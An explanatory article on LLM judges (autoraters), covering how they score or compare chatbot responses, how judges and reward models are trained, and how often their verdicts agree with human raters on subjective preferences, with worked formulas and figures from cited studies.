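# LLM judges (autoraters) and the limits of measuring subjective human preference

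## What is an LLM judge, and when is a preference subjective?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. It may replace a paid annotator, an expert or the user of the chatbot. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) use "LLM judge" and "autorater" interchangeably in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. The judge receives a prompt, one or more responses to it, and instructions on what to look for, often as a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It returns a score or a verdict, sometimes with a short explanation. Single judges are now common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes their spread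 to health settings, where they grade responses against expert-written criteria.

### Why evaluators turned to judges

A program cannot easily mark a travel blog post about Hawaii the way it marks a multiple-choice test, because thousands of different posts would be acceptable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 80 tasks for testing chatbots, including writing such a post. The older automatic method is string matching. For example, ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a response shares with a human-written reference text.

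Google researchers Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) show in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* how scoring a response by its overlap with a reference text can go wrong. In their example, the task is to summarise the Apollo 11 mission. One response follows the reference closely but puts the landing on Mars, and it scores high because most of its phrases match. Another gets the facts right in different words ("moon rocks" for "lunar samples") and scores lower. Newer measures fix part of this problem. A model that turns texts into vectors would place "Moon" near "lunar" and far from "Martian", and a model that detects contradictions would flag the Mars landing. But both still need a reference text, and neither measures which of two sound answers a reader would prefer.

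A judge can work without a reference, and its instructions can name the quality of interest. Rudd and colleagues expect a working judge to rank the paraphrase above the Mars version if the prompt asks about factual accuracy, and think it might rate both highly if the prompt asks only about fluency. (This is an expectation about a good judge, not a test of one.)

Human raters can do all of this too, but they are slow and expensive. By the same guide's formula, a developer needs roughly 246 rated responses to estimate a success rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, and about a thousand to halve that margin. A developer who changes the system has to start collecting again. LLM judges can make far more comparisons than people can. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 qualities, in both orders, which took 182.7 million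 calls to the models. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 years to make that many comparisons at a minute each.

*Foundational Autoraters* (2024) also criticizes human evaluation for its subjectivity and for variability among raters. This is a less straightforward argument for LLM judges than cost, because the variation among raters may be what an evaluator wants to know about.

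### Scoring, comparing and checking

Evaluators use LLM judges in one of three formats. In single-response scoring, the judge scores one response on its own. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the judge to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one or calls a tie. In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives a reference answer and checks the response against it.

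Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. Scoring avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues caution that scores can miss small differences between two responses and may shift when evaluators change the judge model. Huynh and colleagues note that judges also tend to use a scale differently from people, often compressing their scores into a narrower range or shifting them up or down. Comparisons are less sensitive to these differences.

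A reference answer helps most when a response can be right or wrong. In a small 2023 test on maths problems, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged an incorrect answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 when they had the model solve each problem on its own first and then put that solution in the prompt as a reference. No reference answer can show which decent response someone would like better, so researchers studying preference mostly use pairwise comparison.

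A comparison produces a preference label of A, B or tie. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so two people who chose A for opposite reasons produce identical records.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a public dataset in which a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response takes 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors, starting with style, and the other takes 53 words and leaves the choice to personal taste. Raters disagreed about which was better, and the researchers attributed the split to verbosity, meaning how much detail each rater wanted. If every statement in both responses is true, no fact about necklaces could settle the disagreement. Which response is better may depend on whether the reader is standing at the shop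 counter or has a week to decide.

A subjective preference is a choice between acceptable responses when no single answer is objectively correct. Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction. Outside evidence can settle a factual claim, such as that Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon, but whether a response is interesting, detailed enough or suitably cautious depends on the rater's standards.

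Many real comparisons are partly objective and partly subjective. One response may reach the correct answer through reasoning that is hard to follow, while the other reads well but gets the answer wrong. A rater who prefers the second response has made a mistake if the task was to find the right answer, but it is less clear that they have if the task was to say which response they liked.

### What disagreement does and does not prove

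Disagreement between raters doesn't by itself show that a question is subjective, because raters also make mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults in the interface as causes of annotation error, and *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds momentary inattention and fatigue.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with members of annotation teams to separate five sources of problems in labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. These can look the same in the finished data but need different remedies. For example, a clearer guideline may stop annotators from misreading an instruction. If an annotator simply prefers short answers, the guideline may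 well keep that preference out of the labels, but it will not change it.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that researchers reason in a circle when they take variation in the labels as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is genuine. Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice would help break the circle, because people should usually repeat a choice that reflects a settled taste but seldom repeat one caused by a lapse of attention.

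Agreement is no safer as a guide. Annotators may agree, Harvey and colleagues warn, because they all misinterpret the concept in the same way.

Still, any comparison of judges with people needs some measure of how far people agree among themselves. Human-human agreement is how often two human raters give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people tossing coins between A and B would match half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes the chance matches out. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

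κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs and each picks A half the time, so chance would give 50%. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, meaning the raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

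Kappa rests on the ideal that, as Moons and Vandervieren put it, ratings should vary only with the thing being assessed. Under this ideal, variation that comes from the rater is a threat to the inquiry. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but with a subjective preference, the rater's contribution is part of what one is trying to measure. A low kappa may then mean that the raters were careless or that they want different things, and one can't tell which from kappa alone.

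Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which it was in two public datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. After the researchers set aside pairs where nobody felt strongly, raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. They listed verbosity as a cause for 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. They listed errors in the responses, which raters can overlook or weigh differently, for 14% and 24% respectively.

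So most of these disagreements look like differences in taste or in how people read an unclear prompt, though in a sizeable minority somebody may simply have missed a mistake. This evidence is limited because three of the authors inferred other people's reasons by examining the pairs. Their agreement with each other was also limited, with kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58 when a match required the same full set of causes.

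### Three things a judge might predict

Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the judge's input. A private reason is hidden context that the person knows, such as their purpose, their situation or what they expected to read. The shopper at the counter has a private reason, which is that they are in a hurry. A judge that receives only the necklace question and the two responses cannot distinguish that shopper from the one with a week to spare.

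A common objection is that LLM judges cannot capture subjective preference, because the reasons behind a choice are often private, or unknown even to the person choosing. Whether the objection holds depends on what the judge is supposed to predict. It might be an individual preference, which is what one particular person chooses; a population preference, which is the share of a defined group that chooses each response; or an average ranking of models, which is their order after evaluators pool the results of many comparisons, as on a leaderboard.

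These targets can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, Model X writes long answers and Model Y writes short ones. On every prompt, 60 out of 100 people prefer X and 40 prefer Y, but a judge always picks X.

- The judge gets the ranking right. X finishes ahead of Y with the judge, as it does with people.
- It gets the division of opinion badly wrong, because its verdicts run 100 to 0 where people split 60 to 40.
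- It matches the choice of a random individual 60% of the time, which sounds respectable, but its kappa is exactly zero: a verdict that never changes agrees with people only as often as chance predicts.

Two random people from this group agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even though it has no access to their reasons. A judge can therefore match or beat human-human agreement, as GPT-4 roughly did in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, and still be unable to tell one person's taste from another's.

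That study reported how often judges matched individual votes and how closely each model's average win rate with judges followed its average win rate with people. It did not test whether a judge could recover the split when people's votes were divided. Zhang and colleagues found that judges consistently pick a winner on such pairs. The objection that judges cannot capture preference therefore combines three claims that need separate tests: that judges cannot predict an individual's vote, cannot recover how votes split, and cannot rank models as people do. A judge that fails the first test may still put the models in the right order.

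## How are LLM judges built and trained?

The simplest LLM judge is an ordinary chatbot instructed to evaluate responses. Developers train other judges further, either on human preference labels or on verdicts from another model. All of these methods lose much of what people thought about the responses.

### One comparison from start to finish

In the example of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, the 356-word response is A and the 53-word response is B. The evaluator gives the judge the question, both responses and a rubric. The rubric in *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is fairly typical. It requires the judge to score each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, while avoiding bias from order, length or style.

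On the necklace question, this rubric gives A an advantage because it counts detail as a merit, and detail seemed to be what divided the raters. The warning about length works against that advantage, so the judge has to decide which details are useful and which only make the answer longer.

The judge then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning can change the verdict only if it comes first.

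Next, the evaluator swaps the responses and runs the comparison again, because judges often favour a response for its position. Zheng and colleagues used a cautious rule in which a response wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. They also describe a method that needs only one run per pair, with the responses in random order. Over many pairs the advantage of coming first should roughly cancel out, although it may still affect any single verdict.

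Under the cautious rule, a tie can mean that the judge rated the responses as equally good or that it gave contradictory verdicts. An evaluator can't infer from either that people would be divided.

Adding worked examples to the prompt can reduce the contradictions. On pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues raised the share of consistent GPT-4 verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5% by including three sample judgments. But the longer prompts cost four times as much, and the researchers cautioned that a consistent judge may still be wrong. They left the examples out of their main experiments.

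Finally, the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose the judge compares models X and Y on 80 prompts, and X wins 40, loses 24 and ties 16. X's win rate is 60% (48 out of 80) if each tie counts as half a win, or 62.5% (40 out of 64) if the evaluator drops the ties. To rank more than two models, the evaluator can average each model's win rate against the others, or estimate a strength for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula described below.

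### Graded scores and the choice of scale

A verdict of A looks the same whether the judge found the choice easy or nearly picked B. Some of the missing information is in the token probabilities. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the evaluator can use these to calculate an average:

score = Σ s × P(s)

The graded score is the average of the possible scores s, each weighted by its probability P(s). *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", the graded score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34, while the printed score would usually be 30. G-Eval, a framework described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the model write its own list of evaluation steps, then applies the same average to scores from 1 to 5.

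Calculating scores from token probabilities has some practical problems. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) used an interface that returned at most five alternatives for each token, so any score outside those five counted as having zero probability. A deeper problem is that the probabilities depend on the reasoning the judge has just written. After arguing that A is better, a judge may give A a probability of 99% simply because that verdict follows from the argument. Strictly, one should average over all the reasoning the judge might have produced, as *G-VEval* (2024) sets out. A single run is a good substitute only when different lines of reasoning lead to about the same expected score.

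The scale itself also affects the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the longer scales offered no extra precision. The researchers compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This measures whether two sets of scores agree in their actual values as well as their order, and 1 is perfect agreement. Their results for all the items and for three of the six benchmarks were:

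| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (how similar two sentences are) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended chatbot tasks) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did better. With only 25 items from each benchmark, that reversal could be due to chance. The type of task mattered much more than the scale. Models agreed well with people on sentence similarity but only moderately on summaries and chatbot responses, which depend more on taste.

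Changing the rating scale on an open-ended task may change which responses an LLM judge rates highly. After rescaling, a judge's scores on three scales of different lengths nearly matched on a toxicity benchmark, where the average intraclass correlation (ICC) across scales was 0.949. They agreed less on MT-Bench, which uses open-ended questions, where the average ICC was 0.740.

The human side of this comparison is an average too. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the average of the twelve students had a reliability of 0.899, which sounds like near-consensus. But averaging makes a panel look more reliable than its members. The standard Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of an average of k raters into that of one rater:

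single-rater reliability = panel reliability / (k − (k − 1) × panel reliability)

With twelve raters, this gives 0.899 / (12 − 11 × 0.899), or about 0.43, which means that individual students agreed only moderately. Even a judge that matched their average perfectly would give scores that differed from those of many students.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number, with no written reasoning to inspect. Developers typically make one by putting a classifier on top of a language model (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *RM-R1*). They mainly use it to train chatbots. The model scores the chatbot's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

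Human raters usually supply comparisons rather than numbers, so the developer needs a way to get from one to the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap moves it towards 0% or 100%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning without the score of another response to the same prompt.

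Training adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. For each comparison, it tries to reduce the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.47 (using natural logarithms). Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If one step could move each score directly by that much, the scores would become 1.58 and 0.32, the predicted probability would rise to 0.78, and the loss would fall to 0.25. A real step changes the model's internal parameters instead, which also shifts its scores for other responses.

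A reward model is trained on people's choices, so what it can learn about their disagreement depends on how the developer records those choices. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the long necklace response. If all 100 votes go into the training data, the loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which means a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model can then in principle reproduce the split. If the developer first reduces the votes to one majority label, the data show only that the long response won, just as they would if the vote had been unanimous. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the score difference grows, even after the predicted preference passes 60%.

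Keeping every vote still doesn't preserve who cast each one. A difference of 0.41 would result whether 60 people always want the long response and 40 always want the short one, or all 100 people each pick the long response 60% of the time.

The formula also scores every response on a single scale, and group preferences don't always fit on one. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce those majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

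### Judges that learn to write verdicts

Another approach is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on new examples, until it writes the verdicts a rater would. An important early example is FLAMe, the family of judges in *Foundational Autoraters*. Its developers at Google collected 5.3 million human judgments from 102 existing tasks and rewrote them in one text format. Each example contains instructions, the material to assess and the human answer as the target. In one example, a news article's summary mentions a Henry Moore sculpture of a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth". The target answer is "No", with the explanation that the article doesn't mention the plinth.

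FLAMe can therefore judge specific qualities of a response, such as whether it is safe or well supported, while most reward models give one overall score. The developers hoped that a large and varied collection of human judgments would teach FLAMe general patterns and reduce the effect of noisy labels. That is sensible for a factual question, such as whether the plinth is in the article. On a question of taste, however, the general pattern may be the majority's taste, and the training has no separate way to distinguish a minority vote from noise.

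Other developers replaced the human labels with a model's judgments. *Prometheus* (2023) used a varied collection of scoring rubrics and, according to *Foundational Autoraters*, trained on model outputs. JudgeLM trained on 100,000 examples labeled by GPT-4. Chen, Hu and colleagues collected test results that hint at a drawback of this approach. The largest JudgeLM model agreed with GPT-4's labels on 89% of its own test set, but with human labels on only 75% of another test set, PandaLM. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training on GPT-4's labels. Still, those labels could not capture human preferences that GPT-4's judgments didn't reflect.

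### Rewarding the right verdict

Many newer judges are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and the rewarded ones become more likely. For a judge, each attempt consists of written reasoning followed by a verdict. The reasoning can develop in any way that increases reward.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at judging the same pair. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts and five reach the recorded verdict. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.625. Each successful attempt scores 0.375 above average and becomes more likely, while each failure scores 0.625 below and becomes less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

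Training a judge with rewards requires a way to decide which verdicts count as right. For code, tests can do this. *JURIST* (2026) rewards its judge for selecting programs that pass, without using human labels. No such test exists for preferences, so developers have found several substitutes.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on pairs of responses whose winner was chosen in advance. They took 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a model distort each one, then answer the distorted version, and used that answer as the loser. For another 5,000 prompts, from a set of maths problems, the loser was a response with a wrong final answer. The judge earned a reward for picking the winner, and a further reward only if it picked the winner in both orders in which the responses could be shown.

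No human rater compared the responses, so the labels record how each response was produced, not whether people liked it. As one would roughly expect, training the larger J1 model (70 billion parameters) raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on 10,200 pairs with real human votes. The smaller model (8 billion parameters) gained about four points on both, from a much lower start. Learning to spot an answer to the wrong question probably helps a weak judge predict votes, but it seems to help a strong one very little.

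JudgeLRM, the judge that Chen, Hu and colleagues trained, has a more elaborate reward because it must predict two scores. It gets:

- 1 point for a correctly formatted answer;
- 2 points for putting the responses in the right order, or −1.5 for the wrong order;
- up to 1 point for coming close to the recorded scores;
- 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as large as the recorded gap.

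If the recorded scores are 8 and 6, an answer of 7 and 5 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 out of a possible 4.2. An answer of 5 and 7 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The recorded scores come from the JudgeLM data, so this reward also measures closeness to GPT-4. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 78.3% agreement with the human labels in PandaLM, compared with 73.6% for the same starting model after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on a model's verdicts can evidently teach a judge much about human verdicts, but it cannot teach the judge where people disagree with that model.

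RM-R1 trains its judge on existing preference datasets, with a reward of +1 for matching the label and −1 for not matching it. The judge first decides whether the task is a reasoning problem or a chat. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. For a chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies it and applies it.

Before the reinforcement learning, Chen, Li and colleagues taught the judge this style from about 8,700 examples. They gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, the comparison and the known label, and asked it to explain why the preferred response had won. The explanations may be plausible, but they are guesses written to fit the label without knowing the rater's actual reasons. If the rater chose the short necklace response because they were in a hurry, the model would probably attribute the choice to the response's clarity.

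The reward doesn't correct this, because it covers only the final verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that writes criteria, says which response wins on each one, and then names an overall winner. Training on the overall winner alone raised the accuracy of the final verdict from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, measured against reference judgments that another model had extracted from human feedback. This suggests that the judge was picking a winner and then filling in the criteria to match.

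STEP-GRM adds a reward for each criterion. A second model is given the two responses and one criterion, but not the judge's overall verdict, and picks the response that does better on that criterion. The judge gets a higher reward when its answer matches the second model's. With this reward and guidance from reference rubrics during training, the judge reached 65.8% accuracy on individual criteria and 76.7% on final verdicts.

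The researchers had a large model judge every training pair and discarded the pairs where its verdict differed from the dataset's label. This removes many labelling mistakes and must also remove some pairs where a rater had an unusual but genuine preference. For the reinforcement learning, they kept only pairs that the judge got right in two to six out of eight attempts. A pair may fall in that range because it is difficult or because people would disagree about it, but either way the label records only one winner.

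HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset, includes a sentence or two from a person explaining each label. But Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out that the usual training reward ignores such explanations. They use the explanations by running the same model as both a "teacher" and a "student". Only the teacher sees the rater's explanation, and training moves the student's word-by-word predictions closer to the teacher's.

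In one example, the student is judging a story and gives a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion. The rater's explanation had stressed "factually verifiable" details. The teacher, which sees that explanation, spreads its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. The student therefore gets a correction at the point where it picks a criterion, which a reward for the verdict alone cannot provide.

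The researchers got better results when they trained only on the 30% of positions where the explanation narrowed the teacher's choice of words least, or widened it. On the chat section of one benchmark, their larger judge scored 80.5%, against 74.1% for the same model trained with an ordinary verdict reward. The two scored almost the same in maths, where the criterion is obvious. These results are decent evidence that reasons help where taste matters, although the method can only use reasons that the rater noticed and wrote down. It also uses a single winner per pair, and the researchers removed ties before training.

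A judge that writes out its reasoning may also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that limiting its judge to 4,096 tokens lowered the judge's score on a benchmark of difficult comparisons from 88.3 to 83.7, because some answers were cut off.

### A rubric for each prompt

With a general rubric such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail", the judge has to interpret those words for each prompt. Many developers now have a model write a separate rubric for every prompt. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model to write criteria that are specific to the prompt, have a clear pass or fail condition, and avoid vague words like "good".

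The material that the rubric writer sees varies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had models turn reference answers in medicine and science into lists of 7 to 20 items, each with a label such as "Essential" or "Optional". Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, gave GPT-5 the prompt alone. A second model then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score is the weighted average:

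rubric score = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

The following made-up rubric shows how this would work for the two necklace responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what to consider | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes a recommendation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is quick to read | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The long response scores (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67 and the short one scores (1.5 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 0.42. Swapping the first and last weights, so that being quick to read counts for 3 and explaining what to consider counts for 1, lowers the long response to 0.33 and raises the short one to 0.58. Two people could therefore accept every mark in the table and still disagree about which response is better. The rubric makes their disagreement visible, which is an advantage over a bare label, but someone still has to choose the weights, and in this method GPT-5 chooses them.

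Weng and colleagues average the rubric score with a separate overall score, because a response can satisfy every item and still read badly as a whole. When the prompt sets a hard limit, such as a maximum length, they add the result of a small program that checks it. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models, the combination raised one model's score from 80.0 to 85.1. The largest gain, from 61.8 to 71.0, was on following precise instructions. A rubric should help most there, since the prompt itself contains the requirements.

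In a similar case from *OpenRubrics* (2025), a prompt about capturing carbon dioxide from the air required the response to state whether the technology was a significant financial venture. The judge with a rubric detected that one response did not state this. The comparison judges missed the requirement and picked that response, partly because they wrongly found that the other one lacked a date.

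Weng and colleagues' method uses no human preference labels to produce either the rubric or the marks. The training target is instead a model's description of what a good response to the prompt would contain, and that description may be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where a model-written rubric omitted or only partly specified something essential, so a poor response earned full reward. A chatbot trained on that reward would learn to produce more such responses.

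A better rubric writer could fix omissions of that kind, because the prompt shows what the user needed. But it could not write a criterion about the shopper's hurry if the shopper never mentioned it. Users can also supply criteria themselves, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists them as possible rubric authors. A shopper who adds "I have two minutes" to the rubric gives the judge a reason that would not have been in the prompt or a preference label.

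## How often do LLM judges agree with people?

The best-known figure, over 80% of the time, comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. That figure leaves out about a third of the comparisons, and judges have agreed with people much less often in later studies of creative writing, advertising and medical advice.

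### GPT-4 and human raters in 2023

The researchers collected six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench and their follow-ups. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

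Agreement here means how often two randomly chosen raters gave the same label to the same comparison. One set of figures includes ties, and the other covers only comparisons where both raters picked a winner. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question in each pair.

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
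| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and a person, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |

Leaving out ties raises every figure, partly because guesses are then more likely to match. But agreement still rises when the kappa formula is used to correct for these chance levels. Kappa goes from 0.49 to 0.70 between GPT-4 and people, and from about 0.45 to 0.62 between two people.

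The rest of the increase comes from dropping the difficult comparisons. On MT-Bench, the number of comparisons between GPT-4 and a person fell from 1,343 to 859. Based on the percentages, GPT-4 and the person gave the same label to only about a third of the 484 dropped comparisons. For dropped comparisons between two people, the share was about a quarter. Some of GPT-4's matches may be accidental, because its contradictory verdicts are counted as ties along with its genuine ties.

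Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. In Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement with people was ten points higher than GPT-3.5's with ties included, but four points higher without them. Excluding ties drops 49% of GPT-3.5's comparisons and 37% of GPT-4's, so it tests GPT-3.5 on a smaller and probably easier set.

Excluding tied votes, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. LLaMA-13B had a win rate of 15% in writing and 2% in coding, so many of its comparisons must have been easy to judge. An evaluator choosing between two good chatbots should probably expect agreement closer to 70%.

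When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own choice. Some of those willing to change had presumably missed something, while others may have had only a weak preference or deferred to a fluent explanation. But in at least 41% of cases, raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable and still didn't want to change their choice, as one would expect if the disagreement were a matter of taste.

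MT-Bench raters judged answers to somebody else's question, while Chatbot Arena voters had written the prompts and knew why they were asking. GPT-4 agreed with both groups about equally often. This suggests that voters' private reasons may not have often decided their votes, but the evidence is weak because the prompts were different and the Arena sample included three extra chatbots. There is also no human-human agreement figure for the Arena, because each voter judged their own conversation.

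### Agreement across different tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested LLM judges on a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets that together contain more than 70,000 items people had already rated for qualities ranging from grammar to safety. It covers category labels and graded scores but not pairwise preferences, which the researchers left for future work. They gave eleven models the human raters' instructions where these were available.

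The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for category labels and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores put the items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4o, the best model overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but its agreement with people varied greatly between datasets.

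| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One rater against the pooled raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat (conversation, category labels) | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (safety of chatbot conversations) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom (quality of summaries) | correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
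| Persona Chat (conversation, graded scores) | correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The human figures compare one rater with the combined ratings of the group, so they are probably higher than the agreement between two individual raters.

On Topical Chat, people clearly shared a standard that GPT-4o failed to apply. On DICES-990, people agreed much less with one another, and GPT-4o agreed with them less often than chance would predict. The researchers had replaced unusable answers with random ones, but that would normally pull kappa towards zero rather than make it this negative. The other five models in the main comparison also had negative kappas on this dataset. All six models may have used different criteria for safety from the raters, or misinterpreted the task in a similar way.

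Every model's ratings of how engaging a text was correlated only weakly with people's ratings. Engagement is closer to a matter of taste than qualities such as factual consistency. All the models also correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up.

These models are old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Rwandan clinicians and five language models had written the answers. Six other clinicians from a district hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, two to each answer. If their scores differed by more than one point, the two discussed the answer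 and tried to resolve the difference.

The researchers calculated weighted kappas for each pair of raters, then averaged them:

- 0.32 for two clinicians;
- 0.22 for a judge and a clinician;
- 0.53 for two different judges;
- 0.90 for repeated runs of the same judge.

Clinicians agreed with each other only modestly, even after discussion, and judges agreed with clinicians even less. The judges' higher agreement with each other suggests that they shared standards the clinicians didn't. A second judge is therefore a poor check on the first, since both may differ from people in the same way.

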